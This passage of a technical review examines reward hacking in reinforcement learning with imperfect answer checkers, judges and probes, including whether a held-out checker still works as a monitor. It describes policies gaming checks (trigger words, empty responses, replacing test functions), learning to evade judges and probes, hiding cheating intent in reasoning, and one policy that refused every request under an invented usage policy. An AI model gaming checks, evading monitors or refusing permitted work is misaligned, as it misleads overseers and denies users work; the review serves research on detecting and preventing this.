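Neither study tested mathematics checkers, and checkers that compare answers with a reference may make less correlated errors. But $n_{\text{eff}}$, like precision, describes errors on a fixed set of items and doesn't show which shared errors a policy could learn to exploit. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to estimate shared errors and choose a voting rule. For answer checkers, the developer should include many wrong responses in that set, since correlation among false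 negatives is little help in finding shared loopholes.

### Which mathematics checkers fail differently

Checkers that work by different methods are more likely to have different loopholes. The table lists the errors to expect from four kinds of checker, assuming the answer key is right.

| Checker | Wrong answers it may accept | Correct answers it may reject |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string rules | Few, unless extraction goes wrong | Equivalent forms, such as a decimal for a fraction |
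| Symbolic comparison with a tolerance | Near misses on large numbers | Expressions it cannot parse |
| Language-model judge | Stray symbols, stock phrases, plausible mistakes | Unfamiliar but valid forms |
| Formal proof checker | Answers whose formal translation is wrong | True answers for which it has no proof |

Xin's audit is evidence that string-based and symbolic checkers fail in different ways. The string-based checker rejected 25.4% of equivalent answers that switched between fractions and decimals. The symbolic checker accepted every equivalent answer it could parse but returned no verdict on those in set notation. It also accepted some wrong answers that were off by one, while the string-based checker accepted none. The two configurations of one library disagreed often on harmless rewrites but did not differ on these off-by-one answers. Frequent disagreement between checkers is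 therefore not evidence that either would catch the other's false positives.

A rule-based program and a language-model judge are probably the most useful pair among the cheaper options. Persuasive wording doesn't affect the program, and the judge can detect that two large numbers differ. Two judges make a weaker pair because they can share the same weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 criteria that their training judges had wrongly credited. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same.

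Formal proof checkers such as Lean differ most from the others. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that translates an answer into a formal statement and then tries to prove it. Lean can guarantee that the proof establishes the statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem. The system's precision was 84.5%. It doesn't need an answer key, so it could expose a misprint in the key that every reference-based checker would treat as correct. Lean has also worked in training. When the reward was based on the policy's own majority answer, filtered by Lean, one model averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when the reward was based on the true answers.

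### Keeping one checker in reserve

The simplest design keeps one checker out of the reward for the whole run. Huang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, while Math-Verify and a fallback model supplied the reward. They had no run with all three checkers in the reward, so their experiments can't show whether a developer gains more by using the held-out checker as a monitor or by adding it to the reward.

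Where a checker belongs depends partly on its weaknesses. A language-model judge with exploitable errors is dangerous in the reward, but its errors matter less if it is held in reserve, because the policy isn't rewarded for triggering them. Rules with few false positives are better suited to the reward. If the reserve is a panel of judges, the developer also needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues required unanimous rejection, which reduces false alarms but misses any error that even one judge accepts.

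Another design rotates the reserved checker between runs. A developer might train on rules and a judge while holding out Lean, then start again from the base model and train on rules and Lean while holding out the judge. Comparing the runs would show which exploits depend on which checker. The second run must start from the base model because a policy already trained on the judge may keep behaviors that the judge wrongly accepts. This design remains a proposal. None of the ten families of mitigation that Gupta and Joshi list rotates imperfect checkers, and the nearest tested method is Egashira and colleagues' alternation with a perfect checker.

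Rotating checkers within a single run leaves none in reserve, because every checker shapes the policy. It may also protect less than it appears to. Suppose the developer picks one of three checkers at random for each group of responses, and the policy finds a wrong answer that passes only one of them. If no response in the group is correct, that answer gets a large positive advantage a third of the time. The rest of the time every response fails and all the advantages are zero, so the policy is never penalized for the wrong answer.

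Sampling makes it practical to use a checker that takes a lot of compute. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues sent each answer that the rules rejected to TinyV with a probability of 10%. If the rules accept 400 of 1,024 responses and reject 624, about 62 of the rejected ones go to TinyV. If TinyV accepts 12 of those, the estimated number of false negatives is $12/0.1 = 120$, and the estimated false-negative rate is $120/(400 + 120)$, or 23%. Their correction then gives accepted responses a weight of +0.23 and rejected ones −0.77. Correct responses get an average weight of zero because the rules accept them 77% of the time, while wrong responses that the rules reject get −0.77.

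Cai and colleagues tested this with four small models on six mathematics benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average score was 41.1 with the rules alone and 29.6 with a language-model judge as the only reward. Rewarding the sampled answers that TinyV accepted gave 39.3 without the correction and 43.1 with it. The corrected version scored above the rules alone for all four models, while the uncorrected version scored below them for three. In the run for which they report the added computation, TinyV checked only about 9% of responses.

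This procedure can't reveal exploitation of the rules because it never samples answers the rules accept. TinyV's verdicts also affect training, so it isn't a reserved checker. A developer who wants a monitor should send a random share of accepted answers to the reserved checker and keep its verdicts out of the training updates. With 400 acceptances per step and a 10% sample, 50 steps yield 2,000 checks. If the reserved checker rejects 100 of them, the disagreement rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 6%, and an audit of those 100 can show how many of the answers are actually wrong. Moya and colleagues tested sampled audits of accepted responses in training, but used the results to correct the policy rather than to monitor it.

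## Whether a policy can find the stricter checker's mistakes

A policy can exploit the stricter checker only if it can produce wrong answers that the checker accepts. The argument for training on the checker is based on the assumption that the policy can't find a good checker's remaining mistakes, while the argument for holding it out is based on the assumption that a policy trained for long enough will find some of them. Experiments that add a known mistake to a perfect checker show when each assumption holds.

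### Planted errors in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these perfectly, so the researchers could add errors to its verdicts by a rule they chose and still know which responses were correct. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four responses to each. With the perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

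A run is *delayed* if its true accuracy lags behind that of the run with the perfect checker but ends at a similar level. In a *plateau*, accuracy rises and then levels off too low. In a *collapse*, accuracy eventually falls. The table gives each policy's accuracy on 500 fresh problems after training.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | – |
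| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a typesetting marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

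"Delay" understates the effect of random rejections on OLMo, which was still 13.5 points low when training ended. But the error rate clearly doesn't explain the table. Qwen lost 85 points when the checker accepted the word "python", but only about 3 when it accepted half of all wrong answers at random, because a policy can't make a random error more likely.

The two trigger words had different effects because each came with a different way of answering the problem. Policies rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and then did the arithmetic as usual. Once almost every response contained the word, almost every response earned the reward, so the advantages within each group fell to zero and learning stopped, leaving arithmetic skill at the level it had reached. Training on the reward for "python" replaced step-by-step arithmetic with a program that the policy could not run and whose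 output it made up. In one case the policy reported −33.054 for the sum above, which is 79.637.

The pattern was the same with three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Conditional advantage and initial frequency

Egashira and colleagues measure the difference between such triggers with the *conditional advantage*. If $S_t$ is the set of sampled responses that contain trigger $t$, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that response $y$ would have under a perfect checker, then

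$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

In a group of four responses with one correct, the true advantages are +1.73 for the correct response and −0.58 for each of the others. The trigger's conditional advantage is +0.58 if it appears in the correct response and one wrong one, and −0.58 if it appears only in two wrong ones.

To test whether this number predicts the outcome, the researchers trained OLMo about 60 more times, each time with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. Every phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses. The four examples below are typical.

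| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus whether they were common or not. They tend to appear in good working, so they spread as the policy got better at arithmetic, until the faulty checker accepted nearly everything. For phrases that tend to appear in bad working, the outcome depended on how common they were. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy rewarded for it ended up repeating the prompt without answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common. The policy stopped using it as training reinforced correct responses without it, and accuracy ended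 close to the level reached with a perfect checker.

This is a good account of errors the developer already knows about. Calculating $C(t)$ requires a list of triggers and true labels for the responses that contain them, so it can be used to rank known loopholes but not to find new ones. "Rare" is also relative here, since even the less common phrases appeared in about one response in 20.

Policies did not find some triggers. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the checker that destroyed the base model did not harm it. When the checker accepted any response whose length fell within a set interval, most policies hit the interval less than 30% of the time, and the checker only delayed their training. They hit it more often when the interval was wide or close to their usual response length. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result for language-model judges.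 Researchers planted eight biases in a judge, and policies learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, but never found the other two. Policies took longer to exploit biases that were less related to the task.

Unreliable triggers are also hard to exploit. When "python" earned an undeserved reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. At 50%, the policies didn't exploit the word at all, probably because doing the arithmetic honestly soon earned more reward. A second checker in a gate could therefore help considerably without catching every instance of an exploit, as long as the policy can't predict which instances it will catch. A program that always misses the same cases doesn't offer this protection.

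Initial frequency is a weaker guide when the loophole and the task are more complicated. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes and noted when at least half of the responses were exploiting one. Policies that exploited the loophole more often before training sometimes took longer to reach that point. The timing also varied with the order of the problems, the learning rate, the number of responses per problem and chance. Policies reached that point sooner when more responses were sampled per problem, presumably because a rare exploit is then more likely to appear.

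In one of the two settings, a program could earn full reward by passing only the example tests shown in the prompt. Early on, most programs that did so were ordinary failed attempts and few hard-coded the example answers, but hard-coding eventually took over. Hard-coding works on every problem, whereas an ordinary bug passes the tests on just one, so each time hard-coding is rewarded, it becomes more likely to be used again.

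### Near misses and numeric tolerance

Of the planted errors, the tolerance is closest to a real weakness of mathematics checkers. With a margin of 10% and a reference answer of 79.637, the checker accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. By around step 50, nearly all the wrong answers fell inside the margin and learning stalled. Widening the margin to 100% lowered the final accuracy by only another 2 to 4 points, so the extra strictness of the 10% margin made little difference once the policies could produce answers inside either margin.

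Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted region by allowing errors only above the right answer, or only below it. This checker is strictly better on any fixed sample, since it accepts nothing that the symmetric one rejects. But it gave worse results, especially for OLMo, which collapsed, probably because a one-sided margin steadily pushes the policy towards overestimating or underestimating, while a symmetric margin pushes it in both directions.

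These margins are far wider than those in real checkers, but the instruction-tuned Qwen model also failed with narrower ones. It could already produce nearly correct answers, so with a tolerance, more accurate answers earned little extra reward. Its training collapsed at every margin except the narrowest, $10^{-4}$, where it reached a plateau. The Qwen2.5-Math code and the frameworks that copied it use this same tolerance. For a reference of 1043.9201, it allows an error of about 0.10, so training never corrects a policy that rounds to 1044.

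Whether the tolerance matters in practice depends on the answer key. The arithmetic problems all had long decimal answers. Xin's off-by-one answers passed only for references of 10,000 or more, so if a key contains only smaller whole numbers, no wrong whole number would pass. Developers can count how many of their references are large or have many digits before deciding whether the tolerance is dangerous. If it is, an exact comparison would reject all the wrong answers that pass only because they are close, which makes it one of the safest kinds of stricter checker to train on.

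### Using a perfect checker on some steps

In Egashira and colleagues' alternation runs, scoring one step in ten with the perfect checker fixed most plateaus but only slightly slowed collapses. Preventing collapse required using the perfect checker on every second step.

The plateaus needed so little because the policy usually kept the trigger alongside correct work, and the faulty checker's false-positive rate still climbed to 1. Every response on the other nine steps then earned the reward, so all the advantages were zero and those steps did not change the policy. In effect, the policy trained on the perfect checker alone, at a tenth of the speed.

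The result is less reassuring if the second checker is stricter but imperfect. Once the policy fully satisfies the weaker checker, only the stricter one still drives training, which then pushes the policy toward wrong answers that the stricter checker accepts.

### A judge's errors under training

Planted errors show what a policy does with a loophole, but not how often it finds a natural one. The most direct evidence on that comes from the judge-repair experiment in *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), mentioned earlier. In it, a policy of 0.5 billion parameters trained for 500 steps while Qwen3-30B, a much larger language model, judged its answers against the reference. A run counted as collapsed if the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of its 8,000 responses. Five of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, as did 3 of 10 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. In the worst run, the judge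 accepted 5,629 wrong responses. Nobody had shown the policy the empty responses that made up 88% of the judge's false positives.

An empty response is always wrong, so its conditional advantage is negative, and an untrained model seldom gives one. Based on the pattern in the arithmetic runs, empty responses should have died out. The difference may be that this policy seldom earned reward by answering correctly. Even with a repaired judge, only 19% of its MATH responses were correct, so at least 40% of the groups of four responses probably contained no correct one. In those groups, only wrong responses that the judge accepted could earn reward. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with the same judge solved more problems and produced only 96 to 191 false positives in each of three runs. Gupta and Joshi found a similar tendency where policies could tamper with the checker itself, with attempts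 succeeding most readily when legitimate reward was scarce.

None of the 20 runs collapsed with the judge that Li and colleagues had *hardened* by fine-tuning, and on MATH the share of rewarded responses that were correct rose from 52.5% to 87.9%. These figures rely on a rough automatic test of correctness, but the test was the same for both judges.

The new search that found errors in the hardened judges ran on other models. It produced nearly 4,000 candidate responses, and at least one of them fooled this judge on about 10% of problems. Searches on two of the hardened judges themselves found no responses that fooled them. The hardened judges therefore still had errors, but the small policy didn't find them in 500 steps, though a stronger policy or a longer run might.

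Two other judges show that a fixed test can rank checkers in the wrong order for training. On MATH, the candidates from other models included at least one that fooled Omni-Judge on 99% of problems, and none that fooled general-verifier. But in training, the policy never produced the kind of response that fools Omni-Judge, and training against that judge did not collapse. All five runs with general-verifier collapsed, because it sometimes supplied the missing answer when a response broke off early, then marked the response correct. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, general-verifier had worked well as a fallback for a 7-billion-parameter policy. That policy was much more capable and could earn most of its reward by solving problems correctly, so whether a checker is safe to train on may depend on the policy.

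### Forecasting the failure before training

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* examines whether a developer can tell in advance which of these outcomes to expect, using a task outside mathematics. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why a set of access-control rules allowed or blocked a request by naming the features of the request that decided the outcome. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could work out every valid explanation and score each response exactly. The researchers trained the model on rewards from various degraded checkers. The program also scored every response, but its scores did not affect the reward.

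Before training, each checker was audited on explanations of known quality. The *selection error* is the probability that the checker gives the worse of two explanations the higher score, with ties counting as half. The *sign of the gap* shows whether the checker's scores are on average too high (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic). A short pilot run measured how often all the responses in a group received the same reward.

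| Degraded checker | Selection error | True score after training | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact reward) | 0 | 0.87 | Steady improvement |
| Tests only whether the features cited are enough to settle the decision | 0.21 | 0.64–0.67 | The model cited extra features |
| Tests only whether the decision is right | 0.50 | 0.71 | Rewards were all equal on 137 of 150 steps |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.14 | 0.65–0.68 | The noise diluted the signal |
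| Works from rules with one missing | 0.02–0.04 | 0.84–0.88 | No clear harm |

The model scored 0.73 before training, so training with the first degraded checker left it worse than it started, even though that checker's own score ended at 0.94. The audit also correctly predicted that a language-model judge would be harmless. The researchers had informally expected the model to exploit the judge, because the judge's scores were too high at the start of training.

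In the original runs, the loss of true score compared with the exact reward was roughly

$$\text{loss} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ the share of steps on which the rewards differed. The coefficient $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. In a second implementation, the optimistic checkers again did more damage, but the coefficients fell to 0.57 and 0.18. The checker that rewarded extra features had cost 0.22 in the original runs and cost between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten replications. None of the explanations that the researchers tested accounts for the difference. The audit therefore predicts the type of failure but not its size.

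If an audit of a yes-or-no answer checker compares correct responses with wrong ones, the selection error is half the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates, or $(1-J)/2$. On an ordinary sample, it therefore adds no information beyond Youden's $J$. The audit succeeded because its test explanations deliberately included ones padded with irrelevant features, which is what the model learned to write. An equivalent audit in mathematics would need to include near misses, empty responses, several answers in one box, and any other exploits a policy might find.

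Fuzzing can generate such cases with little compute. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* tested a deliberately careless mathematics checker that took the first number in a response as the answer. The checker accepted 83% of wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 23%, and a tight numeric comparison cut it to zero. The tests ran in ordinary Python without a GPU.

The paper also ran 100 generated responses through two existing tools. Math-Verify accepted all 40 correct responses and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. In all ten, the right value appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on what the developer wants to reward. A stricter checker based on SymPy accepted the same 40 correct responses and none of the wrong ones. It could parse only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for Math-Verify, which suggests it would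 reject more correct answers in unusual formats.

A simple search for high-scoring responses found an exploit of the careless checker within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials. But the search chose from a small set of prepared templates, and the paper trained no language model, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly a real policy would find an exploit.

### Why accuracy on a fixed sample is a poor guide

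A checker's accuracy on a fixed sample gives some indication of how training with it will turn out. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Accuracy is much less informative among reasonably good checkers. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned fallback had better precision and recall than the original, yet the policy exploited the fine-tuned version and not the original.

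A policy can find mistakes that a test misses partly because training samples many more responses. Suppose one response in 100,000 triggers a false positive. A test on 10,000 responses has a 90% chance of missing it. A training run with 8,192 responses per batch, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments, draws about 3.7 million responses in 450 batches, so it would produce about 37 false positives even if training never made them more common. When a false positive occurs in a group where every other response fails, it gets the largest advantage in that group.

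The sample also comes from the wrong distribution. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checkers for robots, points out that published agreement rates are measured before anything has been optimized against the checker, and that training moves the outputs towards those the checker gets wrong. Testing the checker on the untrained policy's responses is better than testing it on other models' responses, but it still only shows how accurate the checker is at the first step of training.

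A more useful test is to collect the wrong responses that the stricter checker accepts, even if there are only a few, and look for what they have in common. Unrelated mistakes on different problems, like those in Zhang's programming runs, give a policy little to learn. A shared feature that the policy can add to any response is a warning, even if it has appeared only twice. The developer can then estimate how often the policy produces that feature, whether it goes with good or bad work, and how many problems have no correct response to compete with it. For a language-model judge, a short pilot run scored by an independent checker is more informative than a larger fixed sample, because the policy searches for the judge's mistakes as it trains. The pilot should use the policy and problems planned for the real run, since Li and colleagues' results show that changing the policy can change which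 mistakes it is able to find.

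## Whether a checker still works as a monitor after training against it

A developer who adds the stricter checker to the reward loses it as a monitor. How much this matters depends on whether the policy stops making the errors that the checker catches or keeps making errors in a form that it accepts. The checker accepts more of the policy's responses in both cases, so its results can't show which has happened.

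The table gives an illustrative count for a case where the stricter checker becomes a gate and a third checker stays out of the reward. For simplicity, no checker in this example rejects a correct answer, and the third rejects 80% of wrong answers whether or not the stricter one accepts them.

| Responses out of 1,000 | Before folding in | After, errors gone | After, errors hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
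| Correct | 600 | 690 | 600 |
| Wrong, but the training checker accepts them | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Training checker accepts | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Training and stricter checkers both accept | 610 | 700 | 700 |
| Training and third checkers both accept | 620 | 692 | 620 |

Once the stricter checker is part of the reward, it accepts 700 responses whether or not the hidden errors are gone. The near-zero gap in Helff and colleagues' second run, where the stricter checker supplied the reward, could likewise occur in either case. The third checker accepts 692 responses if the errors are gone and 620 if they remain, but it can distinguish the two cases only because its mistakes differ from the stricter checker's. If it caught just 8 of the 100 hidden errors, it would accept 692 responses in both cases.

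In Egashira and colleagues' alternation runs, the policies returned to correct arithmetic but kept the trigger that fooled the faulty checker.

The access-control task in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* clearly shows that a checker's score can hide errors. One degraded checker rewarded the model for naming the deciding features but did not penalize it for naming irrelevant ones. The checker's score ended at 0.974, while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.692.

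### Training against monitors for cheating

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (ICML 2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda measured what happens to a monitor when its verdicts affect the reward. Their tasks were programming, medical chat and writing biographies, not mathematics. They trained Alibaba's small model Qwen3-4B with GRPO and without written reasoning, and repeated each setting ten times with the training data in a different order each time.

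Most of the experiments used the programming task. A solution earned 3 points for passing a set of tests, which the environment ran by calling a function whose name appeared in the prompt. A policy could pass without solving the problem by writing its own function with that name, which replaced the real tests. Wong and colleagues counted a run as hacked if more responses did this than solved the problem honestly, or if the responses degenerated. Without a monitor, all ten runs were hacked.

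The experiments used two monitors. One was a judge, the much larger model Qwen3-235B, which read the problem and the response. The other was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. Each flagged response lost as many points as a correct solution earned, but the policy still hacked the reward in most runs.

Before training, the judge was right on 86% of a test set. In the three runs where Wong and colleagues compared judges, its accuracy dropped by 43%. The policy's hacks had come to look more legitimate. An explanation followed the code in 5% of hacks without a monitor and 29% with the judge. The judge was more likely to catch hacks with comments describing the code as broken or unfinished, and the share of hacks with such comments fell from 42% to 6%. Each of these features was only weakly correlated with the judge's mistakes, so together they probably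 don't account for everything the policy learned.

Wong and colleagues then gave responses from the same three runs to three other judges that had not been used in training. These judges' accuracy dropped by 34%, 33% and 30%. The confidence intervals are wide, and the researchers suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have stayed accurate. But a developer who had held one of these judges out of training would still have lost much of its value as a monitor.

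### What accuracy before training predicts

To separate accuracy from exploitability, Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as the real judge and probe, even where the real ones had been more accurate before training. With a 90% accurate monitor, a hack earned 3.5 points when the monitor missed it and 0.5 when the monitor caught it, for an average of 0.8. An honest attempt earned about 1.25 on average, and the policy could not learn which hacks the monitor would miss.

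Real judges with similar accuracy also gave different results. Qwen3-235B and Z.ai's GLM 5.1 were right on 85.7% and 85.2% of the test set. Policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of new problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3-235B, and GLM 5.1 lost less of its accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3-235B and hurt GLM 5.1.

### Penalizing flagged responses or dropping them

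A developer can also drop flagged responses from the update, so that they neither earn reward nor count in the group's average. This puts less pressure on the policy to evade the monitor. When the monitor was a probe, dropping flagged responses kept the policy's activations from changing in ways that lowered the probe's score, but policies still found ways of cheating that the probe had missed from the start. Dropping flagged responses had no benefit when the monitor was a judge.

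Dropping hacks from training can fail even when the labels are perfect. When Wong and colleagues dropped every true hack, 4 of 10 runs hacked anyway. Some responses replaced the tests but also solved the problem, so they did not count as hacks, and training on them reinforced replacing tests. Similarly, in mathematics, a developer could drop 12346 whenever the reference was 12345, and a policy that rounds carelessly would still earn reward on every problem where rounding does no harm. A gate at least gives the wrong answer a negative advantage when another response in the group passes.

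Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking, but when they were based on probes, they also led to more evasion. With the heaviest penalty, which was scaled to the probe's score, 40% of runs degenerated, with the policy avoiding the penalty by submitting trivial programs, such as one that only printed a greeting.

An earlier version of the experiment, with three shorter runs per setting, had more encouraging results. Without a monitor, the policy cheated on about 79% of test problems. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review of research on training against monitors, points out that adding a penalty from a probe eliminated hacking in every run, although the probe was right only about 80% of the time. The results probably differ because the earlier probe was trained on examples of this loophole, while the later study's main probe was trained on general examples of deception.

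The later study also trained a probe on this loophole, using responses from three hacked runs. Adding this probe to the reward also suppressed hacking. When Wong and colleagues repeated those three runs with the probe in the reward, its readings stayed reliable. In seven runs with new random seeds, the policies' activations shifted so that the probe scored the same text 0.32 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy can therefore behave well while the monitor loses its ability to detect bad behaviour.

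A fall in the number of flags can be just as misleading. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the policy never hacked, but the probe flagged about 60% of responses early on and almost none by step 400. The flags were all false alarms, but from the probe's readings alone, the policy would appear to have stopped hacking.

Training on a monitor worked well in some settings. In the medical task, the reward gave half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. In the biography task, it gave extra weight to the number of facts, true or not. Wong and colleagues made the judge flag responses more readily and used easier training problems in both tasks, and they also needed a stronger judge for the biographies. Compared with no monitor, the hacking rate fell by 23 percentage points in the medical task and 86 in the biography task. They measured hacking with physicians' reference answers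 and Wikipedia articles, not with the monitor, so they could tell that errors had gone rather than become hidden.

### A gold judge that nobody trained against

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a held-out judge failed more completely. They used Gao and colleagues' gold-model design, with GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters as the training judges. The task was general instruction following, with no reference answers, and the judges scored each response from 0 to 9.

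Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately. Policies trained on these judges eventually earned nearly the top score from them, but the score from the held-out gold judge fell, which revealed the hacking. Other judges had learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. When policies were trained on these judges, both scores rose, and the gold judge's score climbed especially fast after 700 to 1,000 steps. A developer watching the two scores would have concluded that training was going well.

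Liu and colleagues then inspected roughly 100 responses from a policy built on Llama-3.1-8B. The policy had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and add a note praising the refusal as correct, and it did this in every response. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against the trick did not help. The policy's responses also beat those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, where the judge was GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training.

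They also trained reasoning judges on the gold judge's scores alone, without its written reasoning. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, agreement with the gold judge was almost the same (85.1 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect). But when policies were trained on these judges, the gold judge's scores again revealed the hacking. The earlier judges may therefore have picked up the gold judge's blind spots by learning from its reasoning, although GPT-4.1's failure shows that some of the weakness was more widespread.

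Huang and colleagues' mathematics experiment fits this pattern. Their fallback was fine-tuned on its own written judgments rather than GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o still detected the exploit. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a developer should be most suspicious of a held-out judge when the training judge has learned to reason like it.

The failure would be harder to reproduce with an answer checker, because a refusal contains no answer to compare with the reference. Anyone who read one of these responses would also have noticed the problem at once. A second language model or a high benchmark score cannot replace reading a few dozen responses, particularly after both checkers' scores rise suddenly.

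### The debate over training on monitors

Much of the argument about training against monitors concerns a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a model penalized for reasoning openly about cheating can learn to hide its intent and keep cheating. The monitor penalized evidence of cheating that the model could remove without giving up the cheating. A model can hide much less from a checker that sees only the final answer, especially if the checker requires an exact match. A language-model judge that reads the whole response falls between the two, since the model being trained can change the surrounding text and leave the answer wrong.

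*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues for using more monitors in training. The essay accepts that a monitor is much more useful for evaluation if it stays out of training, and that penalizing detected misbehaviour partly rewards misbehaviour that is harder to detect. But it argues that all training relies on imperfect measures, so the practical question is which ones to train on and which to hold back. If the measures are strong and diverse enough, behaving well may be the easiest way to satisfy them all.

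The essay cites experiments on lie detectors by the research organization FAR. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models trained against it with GRPO learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time. The essay also describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to get hidden flaws in its code past a monitor of its output or a monitor of its reasoning, but not past both together. These results support a gate made of checkers that examine different things. However, the experiments depended on researchers knowing which statements were lies and which programs contained flaws.

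Commenters on the essay object that without a held-out measurement, a developer can't tell whether the monitors were strong and diverse enough. They argue that when a measure used in training finds no problem, the obvious explanation is that the problem remains and the measure no longer detects it. The essay's author replies that developers can also reason about a training setup in advance. The author would accept an evaluation that overlaps more with training if this removed much more bad behaviour.

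The objection is the stronger argument where nobody can check the truth directly, as with a model's hidden intentions. In mathematics, an audit can settle whether 12346 is the right answer, so a developer who trains on every automatic checker can still measure correctness that way. But the developer loses a measurement that is practical to run on thousands of responses at every checkpoint.

*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* would permit training on any measure as long as others remain that are not correlated with it, a rule it credits to the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It also describes a method that used probes to reward a model for avoiding false statements, after which the probes still worked as monitors. They may have kept working because they read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the policy's text, so changes inside the policy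 could not affect them. It may also have helped that honest behaviour was easy to find, since the model could simply admit that it didn't know. A policy facing a hard mathematics problem usually gets no reward for admitting that.

The review also reports that a monitor can fail even when nobody trains on it. In a programming experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning with no probe in the reward reduced general deception probes from near-perfect detection to roughly chance or worse. Answer checkers don't read activations as probes do, but Gupta and Joshi describe a comparable decline in a checker that works without a reference answer. It rejected 68% of wrong responses from weak models and only 17% of those from the strongest. A checker may therefore lose some of its accuracy during training because the policy is improving generally, and holding the checker out would not prevent that loss.

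### The missing test in mathematics

Nobody appears to have published the complete test in mathematics. It would compare a run that includes a stricter checker in the reward with one that holds it out, using an independent checker to measure how many errors the stricter checker misses in each. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers work up to September 2026, write that nobody had directly measured during reinforcement learning how much tests on fixed samples understate exploitable false positives.

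Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, have since come close. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems with whole-number answers, using a language-model judge as the only reward. They used a hidden rule-based checker to count the wrong answers that the judge accepted. This checker agreed with a manual audit on 195 of 200 responses. The six judges they tested on the policy's own answers had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on correct answers and the accuracy on wrong answers) of 93% to 99%.

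The untrained policy almost never produced the known exploits, such as a lone brace or the words "Thought process:", so Lyu and colleagues taught it 14 of them by mixing examples into a short round of fine-tuning. In 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, the share of wrong but accepted responses then rose by at least 5 percentage points for one of these exploits. This never happened in 12 runs on easy problems, in three runs without the added examples, or with xVerify, which accepted almost none of the exploits. The first exploit to spread was always the one with the highest product of two rates measured before training: how often the policy produced it and how often the judge accepted it.

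They also repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one of the exploits, as a developer might do after finding a loophole. In all four, the policy exploited a different one. Someone monitoring only with the rule would have thought the problem was solved, but the hidden checker showed that the policy had switched exploits. The result overstates the danger for an ordinary policy, because fine-tuning had given this one many other exploits to use. In some runs, the policy later replaced its first exploit with one that the judge accepted more often, so a monitor built to detect the first would have become outdated even though the reward hadn't changed.

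These experiments measure a judge's errors while a policy trains on it, but they include no matching runs in which the same judge stayed outside the reward. A full test would compare two groups of runs that start from the same model and problems. One group would be rewarded by the training checker alone, and the other only when both the training checker and the stricter checker accept a response. People or an exact program would then judge samples from both groups, including responses that the stricter checker accepts.

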